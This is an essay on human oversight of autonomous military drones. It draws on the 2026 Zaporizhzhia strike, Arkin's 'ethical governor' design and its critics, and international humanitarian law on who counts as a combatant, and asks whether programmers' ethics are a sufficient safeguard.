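# Human oversight of military robots in unconventional warfare: are programmers' ethics a sufficient safeguard?

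## What does it mean to rely on programmers' ethics?

Military robots are uncrewed armed machines that operate on land, at sea or in the air. People steer many of them remotely and choose every target, but some now carry software that makes part of that choice. On 6 July 2026, one of these, a small Russian drone that looked like a model aeroplane, killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front line. According to Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and as it approached, its software picked the object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone instead struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and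 killed three in Ukraine*. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

Before the launch, people chose the petrol station, loaded images of the terrain so that the drone could follow landmarks, and trained its recognition software on propane tanks. They also decided to build it without an antenna, so nobody could call it back. Nobody decided which tank it would dive at, when, or with whom standing nearby, and nobody chose the wall. The software "picked" a target only in the loose sense that it compared the camera's view with patterns from its training and steered towards a match.

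This account is detailed and plausible, but almost all of it comes from the Ukrainian side, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Kramer's sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They pointed to the missing antennas, the radio silence of the whole group of about six drones, and the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars, that they found on board. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a fuller Romanian version of the investigation, concedes that a missing antenna proves little, since a drone can also follow a route fixed in advance. It argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, but a drone that navigates by comparing landmarks needs a computer too. The case therefore rests mostly on the code. Ukrainian officials say they could read it because the module was unencrypted,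 and that it showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. Reporters photographed the modules from two other drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza pointed out in *NYT* (2026) that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

A common answer to the danger of such weapons is to trust the people who build and use them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker The Fourth Law, gave this answer in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), saying that any tool can serve good or bad ends and that a human ultimately decides how to use it. If he is right, conscientious programmers and operators might be enough protection.

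### Degrees of autonomy

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose definition Hindustan Times reports, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. A cruise missile does not qualify, even though it flies without a pilot, because a person has chosen the coordinates it flies to.

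Soldiers and officials often classify weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it, as some ships' guns do against incoming missiles. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks without approval and nobody can intervene. These are not agreed legal classes (Outlook India, 2026), and how much control a person really has depends on how an army deploys the weapon as well as on its design.

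The Lupynis, a drone made by The Fourth Law, keeps a human in the loop. NPR's reporters watched a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot flew the drone by hand and selected a moving car. When a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over only for about the last 500 metres, after a person has picked the target. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Its great advantage is that the drone can still reach the target when the radio link is jammed.

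The Zaporizhzhia drone had a place to go and a type of object to look for. This makes it morally very different from a last-mile drone, though the technical difference is small. Hindustan Times observes that a last-mile drone and a drone that finds its own target can share the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets and leaves the order to strike to a person. Journalists at +972 Magazine and the Guardian have described two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, in these terms. The Israeli military rejects the description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In principle, such software leaves a human in the loop for every strike, but how much that person's review adds depends on whether they have the time and inclination to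 disagree with the list. The judgement of whoever built the list therefore matters a good deal, even when no robot is involved.

### Programmers, operators and commanders

"Programmer" is used broadly here to mean anyone who specifies, codes, trains, tests or configures a system before use, including the company that employs them. The operator launches, supervises or approves the weapon's attacks. The commander orders the mission and is legally responsible for how subordinates carry it out.

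One person can hold more than one of these roles. Whoever loaded the terrain images into the Molniya (the mass-produced Russian drone model that struck Zaporizhzhia) was programming it and may also have launched it. Nvidia's role is harder to classify because it sells a general-purpose computer to students and start-ups, does not sell it in Russia, and had no say in what anyone trained it to find.

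In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, Ayeza Areej imagines a weapon that keeps learning after deployment and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. She names five parties who might have to answer for the mistake: the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that approved the weapon for use. There may be no single party who can fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Relying on programmers' ethics therefore means relying on a chain of people, many of whom will never meet and most of whom will be elsewhere when the weapon strikes.

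### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

Last-mile guidance had become common. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that this guidance raises the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides whether to use the technology.

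There is much less evidence about weapons that find their own targets. The March 2025 CSIS study found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and engage a target alone. On 10 June 2026 a report appeared that Ukrainian drones had already done so. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack near the contested town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. By his account, a unit launched ten drones towards the front with orders to fly three to five kilometres and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them. The unit had no link to the drones and saw no video. It later sent piloted drones, which found a couple of dead soldiers and a wrecked truck.

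*(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (OKO.press, 2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test, that no recording of the attacks exists, and that two Ukrainian ministries did not answer questions about it. Nobody saw the ten drones kill anyone; the unit inferred the deaths from what lay on the ground. Kyiv has not confirmed the story, and its rules bar AI from the final stage of an attack. *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* (24tv.ua) describes the test as a one-off and reports that an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told reporters his soldiers use no drones that select and hit targets without an operator.

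Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had in recent months tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said that the drones targeted fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. His statement is hard to reconcile with the official position, and he is not an independent source on his own side's weapons.

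Ukrainian air-defence experts say Russia began flying AI-guided Molniya drones in May. UA.News reported in *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* that by the autumn Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, was speaking of dozens a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector. His figure counts drones able to find a target by themselves, but it is unknown how many did so. From the whole record, both armies appear to have moved by then from assisted aiming to live trials of machine target selection, though outsiders could verify very little of this.

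### The law, and the kind of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets the standard that all these people are supposed to meet. Its most relevant rules here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object. It might become a military one if it fuels an army, but the attacker would still have to weigh the harm to people on the forecourt against the military value of the fuel. Software that recognises propane tanks makes neither judgement, so somebody has to make both beforehand. In Zaporizhzhia, local air-defence officials say that Russia was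 deliberately testing its drones on civilian objects such as pumps and tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres.

"Unconventional warfare" has two senses. US military doctrine uses the term only for support to a resistance movement or insurgency against a government or an occupying power. The broader sense, which is the relevant one for robots, covers insurgency and counterinsurgency, guerrilla war, proxy war and covert operations. The war in Ukraine is mostly conventional, with two armies facing each other across a front, so it is an easier test for autonomous weapons. The Chasiv Yar drones could attack whatever they found only because their users assumed that everyone in the area was a Russian soldier. Where fighters live among civilians, commanders cannot assume that everyone in an area is a combatant.

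### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak case for relying on programmers' ethics, that conscientious programmers and operators help, is hard to deny. If Fedorov's account is true, Ukraine and Russia tested much the same technology in the same summer with different target lists, and the choice of list affected who was in danger. Kramer reports that some experts go further and argue that weapons ought to carry such software, because a shell or an unguided bomb falls without any check on what lies beneath it. A careful programmer could make a drone that checks its target and turns away if it should not strike.

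The strong form of the claim is that ethical programmers are a sufficient safeguard, meaning that further controls would add little. Such controls include outside inspection, physical limits on the weapon, legal duties with penalties, and the various proposals known as meaningful human control. A sufficient safeguard need not prevent every wrongful civilian death, since no safeguard does. Even so, the claim is very demanding, and it is true only if four conditions hold.

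Relying on programmers' ethics requires that a person can write the right rules in advance. The best-known proposal, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", is a software layer that would block a lethal action unless coded legal constraints permitted it. The software that drones in Ukraine are known to carry is much simpler. The Lupynis recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and the Molniya recognised propane tanks. Such software also learns its rules from examples, so even its makers cannot fully predict what it will do in a scene unlike the ones it trained on.

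People must then keep to the rules even when they stand to lose by it. Azhnyuk told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, Ukraine has lost, and that after a defeat "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI". His argument isn't cynical, and a decent engineer whose city is under bombardment could well find it persuasive. This makes it difficult to rely on programmers' ethics, because good people often feel pressure to loosen a rule for good reasons.

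Whoever controls the machine next can also undo the programmers' choices. The Fourth Law sells its guidance as a module that attaches to other makers' drones. New software can turn a weapon that steers itself only on the final approach into one that finds its own targets, so a maker's restraint lasts only as long as the buyer leaves the code alone. In a milder case, Nvidia intended its minicomputer for civilian robotics, but resellers supplied it to Russia's weapon builders.

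Finally, somebody has to notice errors and correct them. Without a radio link, nobody can do so during the attack, and afterwards there may be no video or operator's log. The users at Chasiv Yar had to guess what had happened from the wreckage, while at Zaporizhzhia it was enemy forces who read the drone's memory. Russian reconnaissance drones may well have filmed the result, so the launch crew could have learned that they had missed the tanks. But software cannot determine whether anyone there regarded the three deaths as a mistake.

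A good operator can catch a programmer's bad rule, but this safeguard is weaker when the same pressures affect both people. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses one dangerous error in ten. If their lapses are independent, one error in a hundred gets past both. If the same order, deadline or fear makes both lapse, which engineers call a common-cause failure, as many as one error in ten can get past both, in which case the second person adds no protection.

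## How would a programmer build ethics into a weapon?

Arkin, who works at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the ethical governor in a project he proposed to the US Army in 2006. The Army gave him a three-year grant of $300,000, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, though it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the result. In his final report on the grant, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin called the product an artificial "conscience". He published enough of the design for a reader to trace a decision through it and see which choices the programmer makes.

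### Why trust a design more than a soldier?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin thinks robots could behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this is reason enough to pursue them. A soldier who sees a man in a doorway holding something may die if he waits to find out what it is. A robot can wait because its commander can accept losing it. It also feels no fear, rage or grief.

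Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and to combine reports from many sources faster than people can. Software could also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this tendency contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their abuses, which might deter some of them.

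Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, made much the same case. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, went further and argued that only ethically programmed weapons, and no human soldiers, should fight. They reached this conclusion by setting aside the major question of whether anyone can build such weapons.

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey in Iraq. The results appear in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), an 89-page report by a team that went out at the request of the US-led coalition's commanding general. Between late August and early October 2006 the team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. Earlier teams had not surveyed marines or asked about ethics, according to Harben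 (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, and commanders wanted the answers in order to improve training. Arkin quotes these figures among others:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
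| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. About 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information.

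The military interpreted the results more favourably. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them or mistreat anyone. She may have been referring to torture, but her statement is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who admitted mistreatment, a figure from the Pentagon's report that the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* also cites.

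The survey is good evidence that many soldiers fall short, but weaker evidence that robots would do better. The 10 per cent figure combines property damage with beatings and leaves out unlawful killings, and the survey had no robots to compare with the soldiers. Some of the findings do support Arkin, since angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically and a machine cannot get angry. Other answers point to causes that would also affect robots. Just under 10 per cent of the troops said that their unit modified the rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force, to accomplish the mission. A unit that did this could load the modified rules into its robots. More than a quarter of the troops also faced situations in which they did not know how to respond, and a programmer would have to know the right response in advance.

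If stress makes soldiers behave worse, it seems sensible to let someone else make the rules. A programmer who decides whether a robot may fire near a hospital is not under fire and has weeks to think, colleagues to consult and perhaps a lawyer. Arkin's design relies on this, since people set the rules before the mission and the software applies them during it. But the programmer is calm because they are far from the fighting, and Arkin also worries about distance. He cites research that soldiers who kill from far away more easily forget that they are killing people, and he mentions the crews in Nevada whose drones bombed Afghanistan and Iraq. A programmer is even further away and may never see what the code did. Programmers in Ukrainian cities under bombardment may not be calm either.

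### The ethical governor

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a governor, a software layer between the program that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which cut the steam when an engine ran too fast. If the robot's control program proposes to fire a missile, for example, the governor can allow the proposal, replace it with something acceptable or block it.

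The formal version uses sets. Let P be the set of everything the robot could do in a given situation, from turning left to dropping a bomb. Let L be the lethal responses in P, and E the responses in L that satisfy the ethical constraints. The permissible set is then

(P \ L) ∪ E

or, in words, every non-lethal response together with the lethal ones that pass. The governor's job is to keep everything else away from the weapon. (Arkin's own labels are longer.) A definition from Arkin's 2009 book, which Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, quotes, contains an important qualification. The constraints have to hold in every situation that the robot can discern. If the robot cannot tell a wedding from a meeting of fighters, the guarantee does not cover the difference.

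The constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, which come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission. The robot may use lethal force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Arkin included the second condition so that somebody would have ordered every kind of attack the robot makes, and it would be clear who was responsible.

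The prototype works through the following steps, and repeats them each time the control program proposes to use force.

1. Sensors and mission data feed a module that turns them into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty, λ. If λ is below a threshold, τ, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better look. People set τ before the mission.
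2. A logic program compares the statements with every active prohibition. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot instead alerts friendly troops to take a prisoner.
3. The same program looks for an obligation that requires the attack. If it finds none, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. A collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release point that will destroy the target with acceptable harm to everything else.
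5. A final component, the "lethality permitter", releases the weapon or keeps it locked. After a block, the governor reports the constraint responsible to the planning software and the operator.

None of this runs unless somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and unless military necessity exists. The governor takes necessity as an input, on a scale from 1 to 5, and uses a table to convert it into tolerable harm. In the prototype, a target at level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 low, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. Arkin's team stressed that these values were hypothetical, but any real version would need a similar table, and somebody would have to choose its values.

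The rule was easy to get slightly wrong even on paper. The main loop that Arkin's team first published optimised for proportionality and then attacked, with no branch for cases where no proportionate attack existed. The separate damage routine covered those cases, and the team added the missing branch to the loop in a later version.

### The convoy and the taxi

In 2009 Arkin's team tested the prototype in a simulator called MissionLab. In one run, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The team had set the control program to attack any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

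The convoy was inside a permitted zone, no prohibition protected it, and the mission rules created an obligation to attack enemy convoys. The estimator tried different release points for a bomb. Some would have damaged the hospital, which a prohibition ruled out, and others would have damaged the apartment building, which was too much harm for a target of this priority. The governor cleared the attack once the search found a point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still kill whoever was in the taxi.

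A human commander could perhaps have made the same choice lawfully, and the code did what its programmers intended. But the danger to the people in the taxi depended on several choices that no law had dictated. The routine starts with the most effective weapon, finds its least harmful release point, and stops if the harm is acceptable. It tries a smaller weapon only if the harm is too great, so it doesn't look for the least harmful attack overall. In the team's sample figures, a bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt non-combatants up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and could hurt them up to 20 feet away. If each missile's chance is independent, firing all four would succeed about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴) and might well have spared the taxi. Whoever chose the order of the search decided, possibly without noticing,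 whether raising the odds from 59 to 90 per cent justified putting a taxi driver in danger.

The apartment building raises a similar doubt. The software protected it by keeping it outside the radius of structural damage, which was 500 feet in the sample figures. The radius for harm to non-combatants was four times as large, so people inside the intact building or on the pavement could still have been in danger, although the team reported that expected casualties stayed low.

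The test also left out the hardest step, recognising a convoy, a hospital and a taxi. Arkin and his co-authors assumed that accurate identification would one day be possible, but conceded that in most situations it was beyond the state of the art. They demonstrated in the simulator that a program can apply rules consistently to facts it already has.

### Who can overrule the software

An operator can overrule the governor through a second component, the responsibility advisor, which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. Before launch, the operator logs in with a name, a military number and the date of their last training, and chooses a mission that a commander has already screened. The screen shows the obligations to fire one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept every obligation. The screen then shows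 any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, a variable called permission-to-fire records whether the governor allows an attack. The operator can override it, either to stop an attack the governor has allowed or to force one it has blocked. One person can stop an attack without giving a reason. Forcing one requires two people to enter codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The screen lists each constraint the attack would break and explains why, and the operator must tick off each one. The system then automatically notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues also wanted it to alert military lawyers and international authorities, and they thought it might be wiser to leave out the power to force an attack, so that operators could only prevent shots.

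This asymmetry is the most convincing part of the design, because killing takes more work than holding back. The second key adds less protection than it seems to, because a superior who wants the attack and a subordinate who is used to obeying are unlikely to err independently. One bad order could get both keys turned. A government that owns the code could also remove the governor, which would defeat the whole arrangement. The emergency stop needs a radio link, which the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia did not have.

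The team's published test of the advisor was modest. An experimenter played a new user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared. The team left for later experiments the question of whether real operators would obey the law more often after reading them. Operators may accept the warnings without reading them, as people often do with software licences.

### What the rules leave out

One of the prototype's prohibitions protected cultural property. Its written description followed the laws of war in forbidding attacks on buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, but its logical formula blocked an attack whenever the program had identified a target near a cultural landmark. A ban on attacking a shrine had become a ban on attacking a target close to one, presumably because a computer can measure closeness. In another simulated run, this rule stopped the drone from bombing enemy fighters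 at a funeral in a cemetery. The scenario came from a 2006 press report that American forces had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so the software matched a decision that people had already got right.

The philosopher Miller (2025) argues that programmers can only make a machine follow non-moral proxies, because moral properties such as innocence do not reduce to physical ones. His example is a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. If the enemy wears light blue, the rule might work well for a while. But the machine would not understand why the uniform matters, and it would keep shooting at soldiers in light blue after they had become prisoners unless someone had written another rule to prevent it.

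The choice of proxy also gives a few people considerable power. Miller says a robot's selections carry out the moral judgements of its programmers, the commanders who deploy it and perhaps their political masters. In an infantry battalion, hundreds of people each have to judge what they see. If robots replaced them, the judgement of whoever wrote the proxy would apply in every encounter.

Miller then claims that there is probably no robust correlation between moral properties and any proxy. This does not follow from his premise, because two properties can be distinct and still reliably occur together. Soldiers themselves rely on uniforms and weapons to tell who is a combatant. The main problem with a proxy is that it works only in the conditions its author had in mind. Miller is more persuasive when he compares war with chess. The board and rules of chess stay fixed, whereas what counts as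 military necessity is disputed, partly on moral grounds, and shifts during a war. Arkin's prototype avoids the dispute by requiring military necessity to be entered as a number from 1 to 5.

Watt's governor served the mill owner's interests, because he did not want his engine to race. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that in a weapon, the interests of the people who design and operate the robot can clash with the restraint that the governor imposes. An army wants to win, and the same army would own, configure and maintain the software that sometimes stops it from shooting. Matthias concludes that this makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposes. That is too strong as a general claim, since armies do sometimes restrict their own use of force. But he has identified what makes Arkin's governor fragile, its dependence on the continuing goodwill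 of the people it is supposed to restrain.

Matthias also objects to treating ethics as a feedback loop that corrects deviations from a reference action. This seems a little unfair to the governor, which works more like a gate than a loop. The description better fits another of Arkin's components, the "ethical adaptor", which keeps a running score called guilt. The score rises after events such as civilian deaths, though more slowly on missions of high military necessity. When it passes a limit, the robot loses all permission to use lethal force. The idea is ingenious, but somebody has to count the dead correctly and enter the number, and the score only measures departures from what the designers expected.

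Matthias thinks this leaves out conscience and dissent. A soldier can conclude that the rule itself is wrong. Arkin's robot can block an order that breaks one of its constraints, and in his opinion survey for the Army, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical. But the robot can block only orders that its programmer foresaw. If no prohibition applies and an obligation does, it fires. Arkin counts soldiers' reluctance to shoot among the problems of making warriors, and cites a much-disputed study of the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement. That reluctance must have saved some people whom the rules would have allowed soldiers to kill.

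Matthias adds that such experiments could end up regulating the battlefield ad hoc, without public scrutiny or democratic control. The search order in the convoy test is a small example, because it determined how much risk a bystander should bear, and few people outside the laboratory would have known there was anything to debate.

In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, the computer scientist Fleischman doubts that anyone can build the governor. He cites the philosophers Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who argue that a formal system covering all moral reasoning would need a description of every relevant rule and fact. They allow that a narrower system might work in a specific context, but Fleischman answers that combat changes too quickly to count as one. He compares Arkin's project with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan of the 1980s, from which the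 software engineer David Parnas publicly resigned.

Fleischman also gives a different account of the Vincennes, which killed 290 people when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's combat system had reused a tracking label that, within the previous hour, had belonged to a friendly fighter coming in to land, so the crew's displays seemed to show a descending warplane when the airliner was climbing. He calls this a design error that undergraduates should have caught, while Arkin blames the disaster on the way people think under stress. Both explanations can be true, which weakens any hope that one kind of error will cancel the other, since here stressed people believed the misleading picture that faulty software supplied.

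Fleischman's word "impossible" goes too far. A governor ran in a simulator in 2009, and cheap drones now recognise vehicles in live video, which would have looked very ambitious when he was writing in about 2013. Coding problems tend to shrink over time. The testing problem has not shrunk in the same way, because testing a governor requires a large set of realistic situations and agreement about the right answer in each. Experienced military lawyers can disagree about whether an attack is proportionate.

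### Better than soldiers

Arkin can accept much of this criticism because his standard is only that robots should break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do in comparable circumstances. He never promised a moral agent or a faultless machine. Lin and colleagues call his standard "a low standard to satisfy", though a very important one. If a robot using crude proxies killed fewer civilians than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier, it would be odd to prefer the soldier because he understands what innocence is. Objections about moral understanding alone do not defeat this reply.

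Most of the advantages that Arkin lists come from taking the soldier out of danger, and a remotely controlled robot has them too. Its operator can wait, look again through good sensors and sacrifice the machine, and a person still chooses whether to fire. Arkin notes that investigators have faulted the crews of remotely controlled drones for civilian deaths, so distance does not prevent bad judgement. But the case for removing the person's decision has to rest on the difference between an autonomous robot and a remotely controlled one, and a survey of infantrymen in Iraq is little evidence of that.

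A lower error rate might also fail to save lives. Suppose robots wrongly kill someone in 1 per cent of attacks and soldiers in 2 per cent. If robots are cheap enough that an army makes twice as many attacks, the number of victims is the same. Umbrello and colleagues acknowledge that low cost and ease of use could lower the threshold for using such weapons. Robots could also repeat one another's errors. A soldier who mistakes a farmer's pipe for a rocket launcher may kill that farmer, but shared software could make the same mistake wherever farmers carry pipes, until somebody notices and changes it.

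People also disagree about whether it is enough for a robot to match soldiers' ethical standards. In Arkin's opinion survey, 66 per cent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. Military people and policymakers were more likely than roboticists or the general public to want the same standard for both. The typical respondent was a young Western man with a lot of computer experience, so the figure does not show what people living where the drones operate would want.

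### When the rule comes from data

People can read Arkin's constraints. To keep them readable, Arkin and colleagues advised against using machine learning in the ethical parts of the robot. They allowed the adaptor to change the written constraints, but only between missions, and the operator had to see an explanation of each change before the next launch. They were responding to an earlier paper by Matthias, who had argued that it is unjust to blame people for a learning machine whose behaviour they could not predict. He wrote that people can check and correct a machine's rules as long as it stores them as symbols.

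Recognition software of the kind that drones now carry in Ukraine has no such list. Developers collect images, label what each one shows, and run a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a propane tank looks like, and an inspector can't read it off the finished numbers. Developers still make ethical choices when they decide which images to include, how to label a man with a shovel, and how heavily the training should penalise a missed target compared with a false alarm. An engineer who penalises misses more heavily will get a weapon that attacks more readily, even without writing an instruction for it to do so.

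Even if a weapon uses learned software only for recognition, the governor's readable rules depend on that software's output. A prohibition on attacking near hospitals has no effect if the network fails to detect the hospital. Requiring high certainty is only a partial remedy, because a trained network can assign high certainty to a wrong answer when a scene differs from its training images. The designers must also have trained the network to detect the right things. Ukrainian officials described nothing in the Zaporizhzhia drone's software that would have detected people standing near the tanks.

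Training can make such a system more accurate, but Miller denies that this is moral learning. If a weapon kills fewer innocent people after more training, it has become better at following its proxies, including combinations of features that no programmer picked. It may therefore do well on every test and then fail in a situation that a person would find easy.

He is most concerned about weapons that keep learning after deployment, because their responses can drift away from what anyone tested. A developer can reduce this risk by freezing the software during a mission, so that the weapon runs the version that passed the tests. But once an enemy learns that a drone looks for a certain shape of vehicle, it can hide the shape or put it on a decoy. The drone's makers will then want to retrain it quickly, and each retrained version needs to be tested as if it were a new weapon.

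Miller thinks some uses could be acceptable despite this unpredictability. Control comes in degrees, and he would weigh how much the weapon can destroy, how far it can travel, how good its data are, and what is at stake in the war. A drone with a small charge and a range of a few kilometres, flying over trenches that civilians left long ago, might be acceptable if a person supervises it and can intervene. He would prohibit weapons that leave the human out of the loop. The programmer can meet some of his conditions by freezing the weapon's learning and improving its data. The manufacturer and the army that buys the drone decide the size of the charge, and a commander decides whether to send the drone over empty trenches or over a town.

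## Why is unconventional warfare the hardest case?

A programmer can write a rule that is right for trenches empty of civilians and wrong for a town, because different things make a target lawful in each. Targets are easiest to identify for ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because a missile is small and fast, flies straight at the ship, and carries no civilians. Tanks are nearly as easy. Only armies use them, so a program that recognises a tank's shape has almost always found a military object, though the crew may be trying to surrender. Even these rules depend on civilians keeping away. The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner over the sea, in airspace that passenger jets shared with warplanes.

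Insurgents wear ordinary clothes and live among people who do not fight. Whether a soldier may lawfully shoot someone there depends on what the person is doing, for whom, and sometimes at what time of day.

### Who counts as a fighter

The 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but do not define what counts as a direct part. The International Committee of the Red Cross tried to fill this gap by holding five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out the organisation's conclusions. They do not bind states, and the experts disagreed about parts of them.

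According to Melzer, an act has to pass three tests to count as direct participation. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. The harm must follow in a single causal step, or the act must be an integral part of a particular operation that causes it. And the act must be designed to support one side by hurting another, which Melzer calls belligerent nexus. Acts that look alike can have opposite results:

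| What a camera might record | The civilian keeps protection | The civilian may lose it |
|---|---|---|
| A truck full of ammunition | Driving from a factory to a port | Driving to a firing position at the front |
| Someone handling a home-made bomb | Assembling it in a workshop | Planting it |
| A crowd blocking a road | Fleeing the fighting | Delaying government troops so that insurgents can withdraw |
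| A civilian shooting at soldiers | Stopping them from looting or raping | Supporting the other side |
| People standing in front of a target | Trying to deter an air strike | Giving gunmen physical cover in a street |

The experts disagreed over whether bomb-makers sometimes go beyond general preparation, and over when voluntary human shields take a direct part in hostilities. The truck driver's protection is limited because the truck is a lawful target even on the way to the port. An attacker only has to weigh the driver's probable death against the military gain.

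A civilian who sometimes fights loses protection from attack only while fighting, which includes travelling to the attack and back. Lawyers call this the revolving door. Melzer defends it, arguing that past fighting does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. A person has a continuous combat function if they have a lasting role in an organised armed group that involves direct participation in hostilities. Such a person is no longer a civilian, and the enemy may attack them at any time until they give up the role. A trained recruit can have this function before ever attacking anyone. The group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists do not have it unless they also fight.

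A man hoeing a field may therefore be a protected civilian even if he planted a bomb last night, or a lawful target even if he has done nothing for a month. A better camera would not show which he is, because that depends on his role in the armed group. Learning his role would perhaps take informants, intercepted calls or weeks of watching, and any of these can mislead. He may also have left the group without telling anyone, by moving away and going back to civilian life.

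Melzer's test concerns the purpose of a civilian's act, which an observer has to infer from verifiable facts. It doesn't depend on the civilian's motives, because almost all the experts agreed that nobody can reliably judge those in the moments before a shot. This ought to help a programmer, but many of the facts lie outside the scene. To know whether a crowd is delaying troops for the insurgents' benefit, one has to know where the troops are going and who is withdrawing. A person's knowledge can matter too, since a driver who is unaware of the bomb in his vehicle keeps his protection from attack.

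The instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" is easy to write. But as the computer scientist Sharkey points out in *Killing Made Easy*, the machine then needs a definition of a civilian, and the treaties define one only as a person who is not a combatant. Sharkey thought that sensors could tell a human being from an object and not much else. Recognition software has improved greatly since he wrote, and a modern system might well pick out a rifle, or even recognise that a group of men is burying its dead. His other example, a child whom insurgents force to carry an empty rifle, is harder because the image does not show that the rifle is empty or that the child had no choice.

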